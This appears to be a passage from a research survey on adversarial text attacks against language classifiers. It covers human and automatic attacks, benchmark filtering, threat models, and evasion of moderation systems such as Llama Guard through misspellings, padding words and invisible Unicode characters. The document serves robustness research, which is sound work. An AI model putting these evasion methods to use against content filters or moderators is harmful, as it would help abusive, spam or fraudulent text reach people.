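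Three people also examined 300 of the pairs, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This measures how much the three people agreed with each other, so it does not show whether GPT-4o agreed with them. The researchers conclude that at least 92 per cent of the rewritten texts "remain fluent and topically faithful". This is a weaker claim than that the meaning survived, because a fluent text on the same topic can still state the opposite of the original.

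In *perturber*, Tran (2026) tests the judge more carefully. The paper presents a tool for checking whether a language model's answer depends on harmless details. The tool makes one small change to a text at a time, chosen from a catalogue of 68, such as a typo, a synonym or a different layout. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs of texts, three times each, and measured how often it classified the meaning as the same.

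A tool that returned every text unchanged would get a perfect score from the judge, so Tran also reports edit distance, which would be zero in that case. Edit distance is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, here scaled to the length of the text. The median was 0.13 for changes to individual characters and up to 0.52 for rewriting by a language model.

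Edit distance can show that a text changed, but not whether the judge read the change correctly. To check this, Tran compares the judge's verdicts on two sets of changes. The judge called the meaning the same for 67 per cent of the changes that should preserve it and 15 per cent of those that alter the content. But the content-altering set includes edits that insert hidden instructions or otherwise change the task, which should be easier for a judge to spot than a change from "best" to "worst".

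The judge approved all changes to layout, punctuation style and padding, and 74 per cent of changes to words. It gave low scores to changes to individual characters, such as replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones or "e" with "3". Tran treats these low scores as expected and says that a reader still recovers the same meaning. If so, the judge was wrong about these pairs, probably because it processes characters in the same way as the models under test. A study that used the judge as a filter would then discard valid examples of the kind that fool a language model but not a person.

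The judge also appears to have made at least one error in the other direction. Tran's examples of preserved meaning include a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", and "Paris" is unlikely to answer a question that begins that way. All 313 pairs come from six original texts, and Tran warns that the scores show that the method works but do not validate the individual changes. The paper reports no human ratings, so its figures cannot show how often the judge makes either kind of error.

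## Adversarial examples written or filtered by people

Strict filters make most attacks fail, but they also reject good substitutions, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no valid example exists. Even with its strict thresholds, TFAdjusted made BERT misclassify about one film-review sentence in ten. People can judge meaning directly, so researchers have asked them to write adversarial examples or to filter the output of automatic attacks.

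### Crowdworkers as attackers

For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues had 43 crowdworkers try to fool a RoBERTa model that classified 93.8 per cent of IMDB reviews correctly. The workers could replace single words but not insert or delete any. After three practice tasks, each worker received four reviews, with instructions to preserve their meaning and grammar. The interface showed the model's new prediction after every change and coloured each word by its importance to the model. Workers had to submit at least 15 versions of a review before moving on.

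Workers fooled the model on 86 per cent of the reviews in a practice task without the instructions on meaning and grammar, but on only 48.8 per cent with them. Academic researchers with experience in language processing fooled it on an even smaller share.

The study then ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews. Other crowdworkers rated the sentiment and naturalness of each text from 1 to 5, and LanguageTool counted grammatical errors. In the next table, the third column is the product of the first two, and the last column covers only successful attacks that preserved the original sentiment.

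| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Fooled the model and kept sentiment | Texts with added grammar errors | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 34.7% | 11 |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 92.4% | 293 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 22.4% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 56.5% | 515 |

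People kept the original label least often. Their texts preserved the original sentiment in 90 per cent of failed attempts to fool the model, but in only 58 per cent of successful ones. Many workers therefore seem to have fooled the model by changing the opinion expressed in the text. The interface may have encouraged this, because it showed workers immediately when the prediction changed but gave no feedback on whether they had preserved the meaning.

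TextFooler found a valid example for about nine reviews in ten if a valid example only has to keep its label. This condition is easy to meet in long reviews. One reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". PSO changed "dullest" to "deepest", a crowdworker chose "simplest", and TextFooler chose "neatest", which turned the insult into praise. Raters still scored all three versions between 1.0 and 1.4, which is very negative, presumably because the rest of the review was clearly negative.

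Among successful attacks that preserved the text's sentiment, the average naturalness rating fell by 0.50 points for people's texts and 0.67 for TextFooler's, and rose by 0.16 for the genetic attack's. None of the differences between people and the automatic attacks was statistically significant. However, only about 48 of the human texts met both conditions, so the study could have detected only large differences.

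The researchers emphasise that people needed few queries, but they do not count the queries that produced the word colours, one for every word. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so including these would bring the human total close to BAE's 293 queries, though still far below the genetic attack's. People also took an average of 111 minutes to complete their four reviews.

### How people chose their words

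Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, examined the word choices in the texts that had kept their sentiment. The largest contrast was in word frequency. People's replacements were on average 1.8 times rarer than the original words (a difference of 0.6 in the natural logarithm), while TextFooler's were about 12 times rarer. People fooled RoBERTa with fairly common words, so rarity cannot be the only cause of its mistakes, though Hauser and colleagues had suggested that attacks work mainly by giving the model unfamiliar words.

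People also chose words closer in meaning to the originals than most attacks did. The average cosine distance was 0.47 for people, 0.44 for the genetic attack, 0.57 for TextFooler, 0.66 for PSO and 0.69 for BAE. These distances cannot be compared with the attacks' own thresholds. TextFooler's average corresponds to a similarity of 0.43, but the attack rejects anything below 0.5, so Mozes and colleagues probably used different vectors to measure similarity than TextFooler does.

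Nearly 23 per cent of the words people replaced, and 21 per cent of their replacements, were in a dictionary of sentiment words. For BAE, the figures were 16.5 and 4.3 per cent, so it often replaced an opinion word with a neutral one. People succeeded more often when they replaced words that were important to the model (a correlation of 0.26), but they did not start with those words. The model's confidence fell mostly in the first six versions. These results come from 43 people and one dataset, and the study did not record the participants' language skills.

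### Adversarial GLUE

People can also filter adversarial examples without writing them. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers filter the output of automatic attacks on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. In these tasks, a model classifies sentiment (SST-2) or decides whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether one text follows from another (MNLI and RTE), or whether a text answers a question (QNLI).

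1. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models. Five of the attacks change words and three restructure sentences.
2. They kept only the texts that fooled all three models.
3. They discarded texts in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15 per cent of the words. For the sentence-level attacks, they kept the texts with the highest BERTScores.
4. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining text. All of them had passed a test on ordinary examples with a score of at least 85 per cent. A text stayed in if at least four of the five agreed on a label and it was the original one.
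5. They added texts that people had written or that fixed rules had produced, for example by appending a web address. These make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items and did not go through step 4.

The next table shows the share of its successful texts that each word-level attack lost, as an unweighted average over the five tasks. TextBugger mainly introduces typos, and CompAttack combines the other attacks' methods.

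| Attack | Rejected in total | Rejected automatically | Rejected by annotators | Share that annotators kept of those they saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 90% | 84% | 6% | 63% |
| CompAttack | 92% | 76% | 16% | 33% |
| PSO | 94% | 80% | 14% | 30% |
| TextFooler | 94% | 82% | 12% | 34% |
| BERT-Attack | 94% | 81% | 13% | 30% |

The sentence-level attacks T3 and SCPN each lost 93 per cent of their examples. AdvFever, which rewrites sentences by fixed rules, lost 82 per cent, but it had rarely fooled the models in the first place.

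According to the paper's abstract, around 90 per cent of the adversarial examples change the original meaning or mislead human annotators, but the researchers' figures do not support this. Most of the rejected texts never reached an annotator, because they had failed to fool all three models or had too many changed words. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be valid. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which describes a method for building a Tibetan benchmark, repeats the mistake by citing the 90 per cent figure as evidence that most attacks produce invalid or ambiguous texts.

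The last column is better evidence of validity. Annotators rejected about two thirds of the word substitutions they saw but accepted most of the typos. However, the sample is unusual. Each text had to fool three models, which favours texts whose correct label has changed, since a good model should change its prediction for those. The limit on changed words probably has the opposite effect.

### Scores on the filtered texts

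Wang and colleagues tested models that were leading systems in 2021. The averages in the table cover all five tasks.

| Model | Ordinary GLUE | Adversarial GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

Wang and colleagues point out that BERT scored below random guessing. This is partly because most of the texts in the benchmark were selected for having fooled another copy of BERT. ELECTRA's score is more informative because ELECTRA played no part in the selection. It had the best score on ordinary GLUE but did worse than RoBERTa on the adversarial version.

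People's accuracy on the filtered texts, between 85 and 92 per cent depending on the task, is also a result of the filtering. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing one random annotator's answer with the majority's, after removing every text on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed.

The benchmark's 2021 scores are out of date, but it is still in use. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) include 576 of its texts in a test suite for large language models and report that ChatGPT-4 struggles with some based on MNLI. Part of the benchmark has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen those items in training. A successor, AdvGLUE++, contains texts that fooled the open chat models Alpaca and Vicuna. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that AdvGLUE++ tests GPT-3.5, LLaMA and GPT-4, whereas the original was limited to smaller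 models such as BERT.

Old attacks can still produce texts that fool current models. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models, which return a choice, a probability or a score instead of written text. One such model, Jev, was attacked with TextFooler, PSO and several other methods. The attacks' success rate on Jev fell from 69.7 to 36.6 per cent when two language models had to be able to recover the correct answer from the altered text. People made the final decision on every change of wording.

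Lan and colleagues kept 141 of 10,093 candidates (1.4 per cent) in the final set. This share is not a validity rate, because they also favoured texts that fooled several models and balanced the set across tasks. All 24 models not used in the selection made mistakes on the final set. The most resistant model got 11.4 per cent of the altered texts wrong, counting only those whose originals it had answered correctly. Some examples that pass human review therefore still fool models of 2026, but a set chosen for difficulty cannot show how common such examples are.

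### What an agreement rule removes

An agreement rule also rejects ordinary texts. Wang and colleagues' annotators were individually right about 89.2 per cent of unaltered SST-2 sentences and 80.4 per cent of unaltered MNLI pairs. If each annotator is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least four of five choose the correct label is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

This gives 91 per cent for SST-2 and 75 per cent for MNLI. On that assumption, the rule would discard a quarter of unmodified MNLI pairs, so the attacks do not cause every rejection.

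Some of the discarded texts are legitimate. For example, an attack might slightly change a mixed review, which three of five readers then call positive and two call negative. They may have disagreed about the original in the same way. A classifier in use will receive many such reviews, but the benchmark will contain none. The 2021 crowdworker study similarly excluded 80 texts with an average sentiment rating of exactly 3, the middle of the scale.

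Stricter filtering rules remove more texts, including good ones. The Tibetan method keeps a text only if every annotator scores its acceptability at 4 or 5. If each annotator independently gives a good text one of these scores 90 per cent of the time, three annotators will keep 73 per cent of good texts and five will keep 59 per cent.

The remaining examples are easier to interpret, because a model that disagrees with four out of five readers has probably made a mistake. But readers can agree on a label even when the text no longer makes sense. Adversarial GLUE includes a question about people who have "influenced" your life, in which PSO replaced "influenced" with "infected". The annotators still matched it with a question about influence, probably because they guessed what the writer had meant.

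Filtering also changes the mix of errors that a benchmark tests. Readers can easily understand text with typos, so typos pass the filter at a higher rate than synonyms. The typo-based attack TextBugger supplied 933 of the 3,218 annotator-filtered texts in Adversarial GLUE, almost twice as many as any other attack. A model's average score therefore depends heavily on how well it handles misspellings.

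### Approving a rule instead of a text

Checking every text by hand takes a lot of work, so Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, had people check rewriting rules instead. Their program paraphrases texts by translating them into other languages and back, and looks for paraphrases that change the model's answer. It then generalises the differences into rules, such as replacing "What is" with "What's". An expert approves or rejects each rule once, and the program can apply the approved ones to any number of texts.

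In user studies, the program found good adversarial paraphrases for more texts than people did. Its rules also caused about four times as many mistakes as the rules experts devised. These results and the crowdworkers' poor record at preserving sentiment suggest that people are more useful for judging adversarial examples than for writing them.

A rule that is almost always harmless can still produce misleading results. Replacing "movie" with "film" is fine in most reviews but not in one about *Scary Movie*. Suppose a rule damages 2 per cent of texts and changes the model's answer on 3 per cent. In the worst case, two thirds of the apparent mistakes come from damaged texts, even though the expert correctly judged the rule safe for 98 per cent of texts. Someone still has to check a sample of the texts on which the answer changed.

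### Changing the label on purpose

Edits in a contrast set do not have to preserve the label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test items from ten datasets. The edits usually change the correct answer, and the expert records the new one. Changing "best" to "worst" would invalidate a synonym attack, but a contrast set can include the edited text with the label "negative". A person assigns this label after reading the edited text, so no similarity score is needed to justify it.

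The experts did not choose their edits to fool a particular model, so the sets are not biased against BERT and RoBERTa as Adversarial GLUE is. Models still scored up to 25 per cent lower on them than on the original test items. But the edits reflect what the experts considered important, so these scores do not measure how often a model fails on ordinary text.

Contrast sets mainly detect when a model keeps its answer though it should change it, an error that synonym attacks cannot detect. Gardner and colleagues therefore also measure consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. A model that answers "positive" to both the "best" and "worst" versions of a text gets one of the two right, but its consistency is zero.

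## When an attack needs to preserve meaning or escape notice

Researchers who disagree about what makes an altered text valid often have different uses for it in mind. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter, a seller posting fake reviews and a researcher testing a classifier all want a text that the model misclassifies, but their other requirements for the text differ.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers should base their conditions on a realistic attacker. The paper deals mainly with images, and nearly all the defences it surveys assume an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues instead ask what an attacker may submit and who will look at it.

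### What the attacker may submit

They distinguish five sets of rules.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | a given input with a change that nobody can detect | none found |
| Content-preserving change | a given input with any change that keeps its content | a pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks real to a person | a disguise that has to get past a camera and a guard |
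| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the attacker's content | spam email |
| Unconstrained input | anything | unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attacker needs an indistinguishable change. A subtle change can help, for example by delaying detection, but an attacker who cannot find one can make a visible change or start from another input.

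How much a visible change matters depends on the people who see it. Viewers of a pirated boxing match cooperate with the attacker and put up with a badly cropped picture. Someone who comes across a harassing photo on social media is a neutral third party. A guard at a gate is an opponent, so a disguise has to fool the guard as well as the camera.

Attackers who can choose their starting text may not need to alter it. They can submit ordinary inputs until the system gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If a filter catches 90 per cent of abusive posts and its mistakes are independent, someone who writes ten different abusive posts has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary text makes this attack easier, even if it stops every synonym attack.

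Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, takes a different view of that trade-off in a separate passage, arguing that the right balance depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison of image classifiers, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

### An abusive post, a fake review and a model test

An abusive post only has to get past the filter and stay abusive. The closest example in Gilmer and colleagues' paper is the "content troll", who wants to get any objectionable material onto a social network and doesn't mind if the changes are obvious. Readers can see that an insult has been altered and still feel insulted. The post also doesn't need to keep the original's exact meaning unless its author has a particular message to deliver.

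Attacks do not always meet even this modest condition. For *TaeBench*, researchers ran 25 versions of text attacks on toxic comments and tweets, producing 936,742 altered texts. Annotators judged 88.5 per cent of a sample of 200 to be toxic. Some of the rest may have seemed harmless before the attack, but the attacks had clearly made others harmless. One attack turned "incompetent idiots running Seattle" into "capable geeks running Seattle", which a filter would be right to accept.

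The researchers filtered the texts automatically and tested them on moderation systems that the attacks had not targeted. On altered Wikipedia comments, Llama Guard missed 77.2 per cent, OpenAI's moderation service 21.7 per cent and NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, 8.9 per cent. But NeMo Guardrails also flagged 60.3 per cent of a set of altered harmless comments.

A fake review has to get past a filter and then convince shoppers, so it must read as if a customer wrote it. It must also express the intended opinion, but it does not have to match any earlier version, so the attacker can replace praise for a cream's scent with praise for its price. A synonym attack can keep every point of the original, and therefore its label, and still fail if odd phrasing makes the review unconvincing.

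A model test may involve no attacker, only a developer who wants to know whether the classifier makes mistakes on the kind of text it will receive. The correct label has to be certain, because a wrong label can make a correct prediction count as an error. Preserving the original meaning is one way to be sure of the label, but a person can also assign a new one, as experts did for contrast sets. The test texts need to look natural only as far as this makes them resemble the texts the model will receive in use.

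### The argument against imperceptibility

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) apply similar reasoning to text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They argue that papers confuse four uses of adversarial examples: exposing security problems, evaluating models on varied input, explaining a model's decisions and supplying training data. Many papers claim to reveal security problems but attack sentiment classifiers, which few people have a motive to fool, and require that readers not notice the changes.

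For security research, Chen and colleagues rank an attacker's goals in two tiers. Fooling the detector, preserving the harmful content and using few queries take priority over small changes, low perplexity and good grammar when the goals conflict. They also argue that researchers should assume the attacker sees only whether a post got through, not the model's scores, and knows nothing about language processing.

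The Advbench benchmark has two datasets for each of five tasks: detecting unreliable news, fake reviews, toxic posts, spam and sensitive information. ROCKET, an attack from the same paper, makes simple changes to characters and adds unrelated words. It is based partly on evasive posts from social media, and the paper includes five of them.

The table shows results against BERT. The success rates and query counts are for abusive tweets. For validity, three annotators rated how well the harmful content survived, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). DeepWordBug, which misspells words, appears in a lighter and a heavier setting.

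| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Validity, abusive posts | Validity, fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 | 1.71 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| PSO | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| DeepWordBug, lighter | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| DeepWordBug, heavier | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 | 1.78 |

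TextFooler's success rate is low partly because its search relies on the model's scores, and the rules here gave it only the decision. BERT-Attack's validity of 0.35 means that most of its successful texts were no longer abusive, so the filter was usually right to accept them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that changing characters preserves harmful content best. This holds for fake reviews, but on abusive posts the heavier DeepWordBug scores barely higher than PWWS. The fake review scores are also hard to interpret, because the labels in those datasets record whether a review was verified or whether a computer wrote it, and nobody can establish either by reading. The annotators must have judged whether the content survived rather than whether the label still applied.

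ROCKET's score on abusive posts was nearly perfect because it left most of the original message in place. It added 180 copies of a friendly word to tweets that averaged 14 words. LanguageTool found about 45 more errors per post, but perplexity fell. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because language models have seen a lot of informal text. Repetition is a more likely cause, since a language model can easily predict the hundredth copy of a word. A fluency filter based on perplexity would therefore accept a post that readers would find bizarre.

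The attacks did much worse on some other tasks. None exceeded 7 per cent on either spam dataset, and the best result on one of the two news datasets was 7.2 per cent. High success rates against sentiment classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could get past a spam filter.

Some later work uses Advbench's data without adopting the ranking. *Q-FAKER* (2025) presents an attack on four of Advbench's tasks but judges the quality of its texts by USE similarity, perplexity and added grammatical errors.

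### Text that has to convince its readers

Tonni and colleagues reply that imperceptibility may be the wrong requirement, but that readers' impressions still matter in many attacks. Besides fake reviews, they mention phishing emails, which have to get past a spam filter and then deceive the recipient. People who follow standard security advice look for errors and other signs of poor writing, so a clumsy substitution can make them suspicious. Tonni and colleagues also exclude attacks that rewrite a text in another style, since a product review in biblical English might fool a classifier without convincing a shopper.

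In their 2023 survey, Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing all ultimately target people, so an altered text is a relevant threat only if readers find it both valid and natural. In one of their examples, an attack replaces real names in a fake news story with absurd ones such as "Donald Hobo". The detector no longer recognises the story as fake, but few readers would believe it.

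Their examples suggest that the two conditions apply to different attacks. For validity, they mention hate speech that readers no longer perceive as hateful, and for naturalness, a phishing email with awkward vocabulary. A hateful message with awkward vocabulary is still hateful, so the naturalness condition does not apply to hate speech.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and say they only want to give fluency lower priority when it conflicts with other goals. How much lower depends on how often a text gets past the filter and how often readers then believe it. Suppose that 5 per cent of carefully worded fake reviews get through and 60 per cent of readers believe them, for an overall success rate of 3 per cent. If 50 per cent of cruder reviews get through and 20 per cent of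 readers believe them, the success rate is 10 per cent. The cruder attack does better even though most readers see through it, but a strict test of naturalness would have excluded it.

### Misspellings and invisible characters

Morris distinguishes attacks meant to look like the original text, such as misspellings, from attacks meant to preserve its meaning, such as synonym substitutions. Conditions designed for synonyms do not suit misspellings, because a misspelled word may not be in any dictionary even though readers usually know which word the writer meant.

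Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, argue that changes to characters are more realistic on social media than paraphrases. They built a benchmark of nine kinds of these changes, including some based on how letters look and how words sound, and found that RoBERTa failed on them. Dyrmishi and colleagues leave such attacks out of their 2023 survey, arguing that readers notice them and spelling checkers can reverse them.

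There is good evidence that software can reverse adversarial misspellings. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) ran successful adversarial texts through LanguageTool's spelling correction. It eliminated 87.4 per cent of the texts from DeepWordBug, which misspells words, but only 7.3 per cent of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms.

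Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a defence that looks for suspiciously rare words and replaces them with common ones. It restored 85 per cent of TextFooler's altered tweets and at most 6 per cent of DeepWordBug's. Neither result shows that one kind of attack is more realistic in general, because the greater threat depends on the defence. Synonyms are more likely to get past a site that corrects spelling before it classifies a post, and typos are more likely to get past one that looks only for rare synonyms.

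A misspelling that readers notice is a problem for the fake review, but it hardly matters in the abusive post as long as they can still work out the word. A tweet may contain only one or two abusive words, so garbling them can remove the abuse. This may be why DeepWordBug's validity was lower on abusive posts than on reviews, and lower still in its heavier setting.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible form. In 2022, Boucher and colleagues studied attacks that use them. The reader sees the original text, while the classifier receives a different sequence of numbers. The altered text meets even the strictest requirements for preserved meaning and natural appearance, but it could still fail a limit on the number of changed characters.

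An adversarial example that uses invisible characters is clearly valid, but it is unclear what it reveals about the model. A developer can often remove these characters before the text reaches the classifier, so a failure may come from how the system prepares its input and have little bearing on how well the model handles language. Whoever runs a moderation service has to fix the failure either way, but a researcher can't use it to learn whether a model understands synonyms.

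### What a wrong answer on distorted text reveals

Some distorted texts have no clear label. If readers cannot tell whether a scrambled review is positive or negative, there is no correct answer to compare with the model's. A classifier with only two categories must still output one.

The model's confidence can still reveal a fault. Labelling gibberish "positive" with a probability of 52 per cent is reasonable, but 99 per cent is not. The fault does little harm in a moderation filter that publishes gibberish, but it is a real problem in a program that approves insurance claims based on gibberish.

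Invalid examples can also help explain a model. If replacing "best" with "worst" sharply lowers its score, the model evidently uses that word. The replacement also changes the correct label, but that does not matter for this purpose.

Researchers disagree more about whether invalid or unnatural examples make good training data. Zhang and colleagues accept visible errors only when the goal is to make the model more robust, because people and grammar checkers would stop such texts in a real attack. Chen and colleagues take almost the opposite view, accepting visible errors in a real attack but wanting high-quality examples with small changes for training.

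### Training on unrealistic attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022) tested whether unrealistic attacks that take little compute can help protect a model against realistic ones. They trained DistilBERT for one epoch on ordinary text and four on adversarial examples from either DeepWordBug or TextFooler. They then generated new attacks against each model with TextFooler and PWWS. The table shows accuracy under attack.

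| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| MR | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings helped in every row, but always less than training on TextFooler's texts, and extending it to 20 epochs brought no further benefit. Dyrmishi and colleagues report a gap between the two of up to 16.94 percentage points. That is the largest gap under PWWS, but under TextFooler the gap on offensive tweets is 24 points. Each kind of training lowered ordinary accuracy by two to four points on at least one dataset other than AG News, although they call the loss negligible, as it was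 on AG News.

They explain the result by where the examples lie in the model's internal representation of texts. Misspellings and synonym swaps move a text in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.9, which would account for the partial protection. But TextFooler's examples are more scattered, so training on them covers more of the places where the model fails.

The experiment does not show that realism makes the difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat TextFooler and PWWS as realistic because synonym attacks aim to satisfy all four of Morris and colleagues' constraints, but human raters have found that both attacks often change the meaning. The experiment therefore compares training on swapped words with training on misspelled ones, and the models trained on swapped words resisted swapped words better. Testing both models against misspellings would have shown whether training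 on misspellings helps more against misspellings.

The same paper gives another reason to doubt that realism is essential. Training a detector of malicious network traffic on adversarial examples protected it fully, whether the examples obeyed or broke the technical rules of real traffic.

As with Hauser and colleagues' defence, accuracy under attack is a doubtful measure of success because it counts the original label as correct even when the attack has reversed the text's meaning.

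*TaeBench* tested whether filtering improves training data. Before adversarial training, a DistilBERT toxicity detector missed 75.0 per cent of the altered toxic comments in the test set. Training on unfiltered examples cut this to 16.6 per cent, and training on filtered ones cut it to 14.6 per cent. With a second detector, training on the unfiltered examples worked very slightly better. The comparison is only a weak test of the effect of invalid data, because nearly nine in ten of the unfiltered texts were already toxic.

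The labels in the training set mattered more than the filter. Both kinds of training raised DistilBERT's false alarms on altered harmless comments, from 56.4 per cent to about 75 per cent. All the added examples were toxic, so the model may have learned to treat tampering as a sign of abuse. When the researchers added a balanced set of altered harmless comments, false alarms fell to 53.0 per cent, and the detector still missed only 16.3 per cent of the toxic ones.

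### Guarantees over sets of substitutions

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Some defences aim for a guarantee that no search could succeed. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues published a method for word substitutions in 2019. It gives each word xᵢ a set S(xᵢ) of allowed words, including xᵢ itself, and tries to prove that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x₁) × S(x₂) × … × S(xₙ)

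In other words, the model's answer must stay the same whichever combination of allowed words the attacker chooses.

There are too many combinations to check separately, so the method calculates bounds. For example, a classifier might add up a score for each word and answer "positive" if the total is above zero. In "good, clever film", the allowed words for "good" score between 0.8 and 2, those for "clever" between −0.5 and 1.5, and "film" always scores 0. The lowest possible total is 0.3, so the answer is "positive" for every combination. For a neural network, the method computes the range of values that each number in each layer can take. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the proof can fail even when no successful attack exists.

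The proof concerns the model's answer and does not involve a reader. If the set for "best" includes "worst", the model is guaranteed to call "It ranks among willams' worst screen work" positive. This satisfies the guarantee, but the guaranteed answer is wrong, as it was for some inputs to Tramèr and colleagues' certified digit classifier.

The assumption that every allowed word keeps the label is hard to satisfy because the sets contain so many words. A 20-word sentence with eight replacements for each word has 160 possible replacements. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reversing the label, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 4 per cent. Even if each replacement is harmless on its own, several together might change the label.

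Human evidence on this point is indirect. FGA, the faster genetic attack, comes from the same 2019 paper. In the 2023 survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers assigned the original label to FGA's texts almost as often as to unaltered reviews. This suggests the replacements usually don't change the label. However, a guarantee covers every combination of replacements, so the rare ones that do change the label matter as much as the typical ones.

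Smaller sets make the assumption more plausible but cover fewer attacks. A set that allows little more than replacing "film" with "movie" would rarely change a label, but a model could satisfy the guarantee and still fail on most good paraphrases and any misspelling.
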